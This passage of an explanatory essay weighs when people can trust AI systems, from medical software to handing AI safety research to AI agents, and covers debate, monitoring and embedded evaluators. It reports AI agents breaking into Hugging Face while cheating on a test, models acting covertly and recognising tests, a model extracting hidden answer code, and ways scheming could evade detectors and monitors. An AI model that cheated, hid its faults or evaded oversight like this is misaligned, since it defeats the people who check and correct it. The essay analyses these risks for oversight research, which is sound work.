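If reviewers found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 1.2 per cent, which could still mean up to about 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals. Ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 reviewed renewals without a mistake, and the result would apply only to that version of the system and to similar patients. Random checks should therefore continue for as long as the system runs, with reviewers the company doesn't pay. The checks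 should include refused renewals, since a patient who goes without blood pressure tablets can also come to harm.

The law on who pays for a mistake is unsettled. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can be responsible for using an opaque system, just as she is for using an MRI scanner she couldn't explain. This argument applies only when a doctor is using the system. For autonomous systems, the American Medical Association holds that developers should accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses. The maker of IDx-DR agreed to accept it, and Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for its system.

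Making the company pay gives it a reason to keep checking its product, but only for mistakes that patients can prove, as with lawsuits against surgeons. A woman whose cancer the system missed might not find out for three years, and would then have to show that a competent radiologist would have seen it.

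## Deferring to advanced AI on work people cannot check

A hospital that lets software read mammograms will eventually learn about many of the cancers the software missed. An AI company that asks an AI system how to make the next system safe may not get such feedback. Few people could do the work themselves, and the company might discover a mistake only after the next system is in use.

AI systems already do a good deal of AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, estimated how much these systems had sped up work at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3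 times. AI's research work probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

A company can end up deferring to AI without deciding to. Suppose its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, finish 5,000 research tasks a day that would each take a person four hours. Checking each result for ten minutes would require more than 100 full-time reviewers, and ten minutes is seldom enough to find a subtle mistake in four hours' work. The reviewers could keep approving results, but they would no longer know whether the work was good.

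### A surgeon and an AI system compared

A developer can give an AI system the same problem a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which no hospital could do with a surgeon. The Zurich researchers needed 180 visits to see how dentists responded to one patient dressed in two different ways. A similar comparison with an AI system might take minutes. Many systems also write out their reasoning before they answer, and interpretability researchers try to work out what a system is doing from its internal calculations.

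Copies of an AI system share its faults. A hospital with 1,000 surgeons, each with a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, should expect about ten corrupt surgeons, and the other 990 might notice them. If a company runs 1,000 copies of one AI system that has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, the average is also ten, but either every copy will be corrupt or none will. If every copy is corrupt, there will be no honest ones to notice.

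An AI system's record also goes out of date sooner. METR's *Updates* lists a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Six months after a system has passed 3,000 checks, it may have a successor that has no record of its own.

| Remedy for human experts | Does it carry over to advanced AI? |
|---|---|
| Second opinion | Hardly, between copies of one system. Another company's system helps more, though both may have learned from much of the same text. |
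| Examinations | Yes for skill, but each new version needs its own. |
| Track record | Yes for work that someone can later check, which excludes much of the work in question. |
| Random audit | Yes for measuring common mistakes, but the system has no income or licence to lose. |
| Undisclosed test cases | Partly. They are cheap to run by the thousand, but the system may recognise them. |
| Counting bad outcomes | Yes for small, frequent failures. A catastrophe may leave no chance to use the lesson. |
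| Separating diagnosis from treatment | Yes. One system can propose a plan and a different one can assess it. |
| Disclosing conflicts of interest | Only for the developer. Nobody can yet list an AI system's aims with confidence. |
| Fines and lawsuits | Only for the developer. |

Lawsuits against developers have begun. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The threat of a lawsuit may make a company check its systems more carefully, but it has no direct effect on a system that doesn't care about the company's money.

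When an AI system behaves badly and is caught, the developer can train it not to repeat the behaviour, which is the closest thing to penalising the system itself. This training may teach the system to behave well in general, or only where the developer checks.

### Two conditions for a handover

People leak secrets, make mistakes and learn to ignore alarms, which weakens the usual assumption that keeping them in charge makes AI research safer. Handing safety research to AI agents would be an improvement if the agents were more capable than the people they replaced at every part of the work, and at least as trustworthy with all of it.

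A developer can test capability much as an employer would, by having experts question the agents and work alongside them for several months. It can also remove all safety research since 2024 from a system's training data, then see whether the system rediscovers the main results. This second test would be expensive, and success on solved problems is weaker evidence of ability on unsolved ones. Still, an incompetent system would probably fail it.

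Trustworthiness is harder to verify than competence, because a dishonest system also has good reason to pass the tests. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is dishonest. If honest systems pass a test of good behaviour 99 per cent of the time and dishonest ones 95 per cent, a pass lowers that chance only to 9.6 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is incompetent. If competent systems pass a test of skill 99 per cent of the time and incompetent ones only 5 per cent, a pass lowers that chance to about 0.6 per cent.

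The agents also have to stay trustworthy for the whole task, which might amount to years of human research, but most tests last only hours or weeks.

The main argument for trusting the agents is that if they behave at least as safely as people in tests, the tests resemble the real task, and the agents aren't faking, they will probably behave safely on the task too, since good behaviour usually carries over to similar work. It would be very strange for a system to behave well in every test and badly from the first day of the handover, unless an attacker had tampered with it or it had been waiting for a chance to misbehave. This seems right, but most of the problem is ruling out faking, and the argument leaves that to the developer.

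No practical test resembles years of research, so advocates of a handover suggest lengthening the task in steps. Agents that people trust with three months of research would build and test agents to be trusted with six months of research, and so on. Five doublings would reach eight years. If each step independently had a 95 per cent chance of preserving good behaviour, the chance of all five succeeding would be about 77 per cent.

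Advocates reply that errors need not accumulate, because each generation of AI can repair the errors of the one before. However, a generation whose standards had slipped might not recognize those errors. Repair also depends on the agents going wrong at different times and in different ways, so that some notice when others drift. Copies of one system may go wrong together, since an idea that misleads one could mislead them all.

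A weaker argument is that incentives could make the agents behave well, just as employees often behave well because they want to keep their jobs. A company could promise its agents a share of future profits and pay them for reporting each other's misconduct. It could also keep records so that it can reward good behaviour later. This works only if the agents want what the company offers and believe that it will pay. The agents must also have different goals, because those with the same goal would have little reason to report each other. Paying for reports might also produce false ones.

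Timing is a bigger problem. The merchant Trifonov was honest only while the officer's posting lasted. After a full handover, people might no longer be able to withhold a reward or impose a penalty, so the agents' incentives would be weakest when people depended most on the agents. Incentives may be worth including because they take little effort to add, but they are poor grounds for a handover.

### Redwood's hope for a good enough start

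*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sets out a more detailed plan. Under full deference, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing dangers from outside the company and making strategic decisions. People would keep control of long-run questions, such as how Earth should be governed, and the systems would still accept correction from them.

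For most of the plan, Redwood assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming, in which a system secretly works against them, and that systems don't behave differently because they recognise a test. Redwood acknowledges that these assumptions remove much of the difficulty of verifying trustworthiness.

Even a system with no hidden aims may do poor research because its training rewarded work that looked good to people. Redwood wants systems that pursue their developers' interests even on messy, conceptually confusing work, where feedback is poor and nobody can check the result well. It also wants them to be wise, which includes forming accurate beliefs even when nothing corrects them.

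Redwood hopes that the first systems, even if imperfect, will be good enough to make their successors more trustworthy and wiser, and that those successors will do the same for the next generation. It calls the range of good enough starting points the "Basin of Good Deference".

An invented example shows how such a basin could work. Suppose each generation adds one new flaw and repairs a share of those it inherits, but a more flawed system is worse at repairs. With F flaws, it repairs a share of 0.6 − 0.05F, or none if that is below zero. The next generation therefore has

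F − (0.6 − 0.05F)F + 1

flaws. A system that starts with nine is followed by one with 8.65, and the number eventually settles at two. A system that starts with 11 is followed by one with 11.45, and things get steadily worse. The edge of the basin is at ten. If each generation added two flaws instead of one, there would be no basin at all, and flaws would accumulate from any starting point.

A developer would not know any of these numbers. Redwood says it is unclear how the basin works, how easy it is to reach, and "whether this is real", though it is fairly confident that something like it exists. It also doesn't know how much effort staying in the basin would take, which might be negligible or ten times the effort the developer puts into making its systems more capable. A developer with close rivals would find it hard to make the larger effort.

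Redwood suggests deferring only to systems slightly more capable than the work requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. A system no cleverer than a top human expert might still work more than 30 times as fast. Deference can also be partial. If the systems are good at research but bad at strategy, people can keep making strategic decisions until later systems improve.

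Redwood thinks that if the start is good, the systems have perhaps a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead over rivals, such as a month. This is one informed guess about something nobody has tried, and it does not cover the chance of a bad start, which the developer most needs to know.

### The case for waiting

Redwood says that deferring to AI in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time for safety work would be "highly preferable". It defends rushing only as the likely best option for a developer that can't get more time. thezvi doesn't accept that the rush is inevitable: "We could stop the labs. The labs could choose to stop."

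Critics of a handover also doubt that people can train a system to answer questions well when they can't judge the answers. Suppose a foundation wrongly believes that powerful AI is decades away, and trains an AI adviser by rewarding the answers its staff find convincing. The adviser may learn to tell the staff that powerful AI is decades away, because they will tend to reward answers that match their belief. A more capable system would also be better at learning what the staff want to hear.

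The same difficulty affects attempts to remove scheming. A developer that detects scheming can train the system until the detector no longer finds any, but the system may only have learned to avoid detection. The developer could check for this with a second detector that was not used in training. If that detector still finds scheming, the training has failed, but if it finds none, the system may have become honest or may have learned to evade both detectors. The check also becomes less informative each time the developer uses it to choose between training methods, because this selects for methods that leave scheming the second detector misses.

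Advocates agree that this requires constant suspicion, but think developers can still make progress through careful experiments. The disagreement is partly about whether developers can learn from failure as other engineers do. An engineer can see a bridge sag, but a developer may mistake a failure for a success if the system has learned to hide it.

Waiting is not always safer, because a rival may build a dangerous system in the meantime. In the earlier threshold example with an extra damage of 50, a client needed to be 99.4 per cent sure that the expert was faithful. If her fallback carried a 40 per cent chance of the same disaster, she would need to be only 60 per cent sure. So two people who trust an AI system equally can disagree about handing work over to it because they disagree about the danger from rivals. A company that wants to move fast has a motive to exaggerate that danger, so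 someone else should estimate it.

Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to improve verification. That is a reason to give AI systems the parts of safety research that people can check and to withhold the rest for as long as possible.

### Whether to believe the tests

The doctors observed in Tanzania soon returned to their usual habits, but an AI system that recognises a test could keep up its test behaviour for as long as the test lasts. Researchers call this ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness.

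*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, to train such behaviour away. They taught two OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information. In one of the models, o3, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers altered this awareness and found that the models acted covertly less often when they were more aware of being tested, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

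Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests as tests and always behaves well in them. If it acts covertly in 4 per cent of the rest, its overall rate in tests will be 0.4 per cent. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate could be 4 per cent, ten times as high.

Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model might be worse at recognising tests, or it might recognise them without saying so. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because METR (2026) saw the same model reason a good deal about its situation and the test environment.

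METR had trouble measuring even the model's ability. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in this way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated these attempts.

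| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does its assigned work. Counting it as success comes closer to measuring what the model can achieve by any means, which may matter more to someone worried about what it could do unsupervised. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, largely from the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI supplied.

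METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring because the model's faults were fairly easy to see and OpenAI had found and reported others, which suggests that OpenAI would notice worse ones. METR added that it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to hide them.

Both visible faults and their absence can be bad news for a developer, so it needs separate evidence of how well its monitors work. A hospital can test an auditor in this way by planting files with known answers. For AI, METR lists a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and one of Redwood's tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR had run a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. If a monitor misses misconduct that testers stage on purpose, a month without alerts is weak evidence that no misconduct occurred.

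Much of this monitoring depends on reading the reasoning a system writes before it acts. OpenAI avoids training its models to make this reasoning look good, because a model penalised for writing down a bad intention might keep the intention and stop writing it down. METR considers this a good practice. But the reasoning may become less useful anyway. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

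METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* advises assessors to check whether training may be hiding evidence of worse problems. They need to see what the developer penalised during training and what the model did before and after, because they can't find this out by testing the finished model alone.

### Letting two systems argue

A large piece of AI research might contain 2,000 steps, and a mistake in any one of them could ruin the conclusion. If one step is wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Random audits are good for estimating how common mistakes are, but they can easily miss a single mistake that ruins the conclusion.

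Debate is a way to direct the reviewer's attention. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, and the developer trains them to win. If one defends a flawed calculation of 2,000 steps, the other can identify which half contains the flaw, then which quarter, and so on. After eleven such exchanges, the judge has only one step to check.

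Debate between AI systems relies on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Levy's warning that polished debaters outshine genuine experts is less of a concern here, because both debaters can be equally skilled. But two copies of one system may overlook the same flaw, and then the judge never hears about it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models that had read a story debate the answer to a question about it, in front of judges who had not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker language models acting as judges scored 76 per cent, compared with 48. These results are encouraging, but the debaters could quote the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, whereas strategic advice about AI rarely comes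 with a text that settles the matter.

Results on other tasks have been less clear. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Debate beat consultancy when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but otherwise the results of that comparison were mixed.

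An honest debater can also lose because it can't find the mistake in an argument it knows is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it can express doubt without locating the error. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the honest debater can win without far more computing power than its opponent. One assumption is that tiny changes in those estimates don't change the conclusion. A long chain of reasoning that fails if any link fails may not satisfy this assumption.

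Debate therefore looks more promising for technical questions in safety research, such as whether an experiment supports its stated conclusion. Two debaters could argue indefinitely about whether to delay a new system for six months, because that decision involves judgements about politics and rivals. Redwood most wants reliable deference on this kind of work.

### Outside evaluators

Most people can't inspect an AI company's systems, so they depend on evaluators who can. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company has begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR staff received office space, company computers and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions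 and can remove only information in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says their access falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint. The table shows the arrangements at both companies.

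| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can remove some confidential details |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Safety practices, as an embedded evaluator | Anthropic pays it and has other business with it |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company | OpenAI selects which staff it can speak to |
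| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Accenture seems to be in the weakest position to judge Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but the staff who run the joint business may still not want to upset Anthropic.

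A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Apollo's work at OpenAI resembles an outside check on a safety case, and OpenAI says Apollo's assessments complement its own safety cases. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert the company's safeguards, that strong tests do not elicit such subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

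Breaking the argument into claims makes it easier to check, but the claims depend on each other. Suppose the tests, the records of internal use and the monitoring of reasoning would each miss a subversive model half the time. If they failed independently, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But a model good at hiding might get past all of them, so the chance could be close to one in two. Apollo's examination of training is useful partly because it doesn't rely on seeing the finished model misbehave.

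Evaluators sometimes reject a company's argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and said its earlier research had shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. METR published this finding even though it was unwelcome, which is better evidence of its independence than a contract would be.

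But readers often can't check the evaluator. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's business. He also said this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. How much outsiders can see varies a good deal between assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published earlier in the year, covered four companies and had no important evidence removed, apart from exceptions it noted.

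Two evaluators with the same access could reduce the problem by writing their conclusions separately before comparing them. Readers still wouldn't see the evidence, but they would know whether the evaluators had independently reached the same view of it. The evaluators should also say what they couldn't examine. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo may report findings from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

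The embedded evaluations are voluntary, and the evaluators' main power is to publish. thezvi points out that none of the four at OpenAI will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. At Bristol, there was confusion over who should act on bad results. An AI company could avoid this by stating in advance which findings would make it stop a training run and who would decide. That person's pay should preferably not depend on the next release.

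Evaluators also need enough time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports often left out key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. So the people checking the AI had to rely on AI whose work they couldn't fully check. Future investigators could plant known incidents in the material and publish how many their agents miss.
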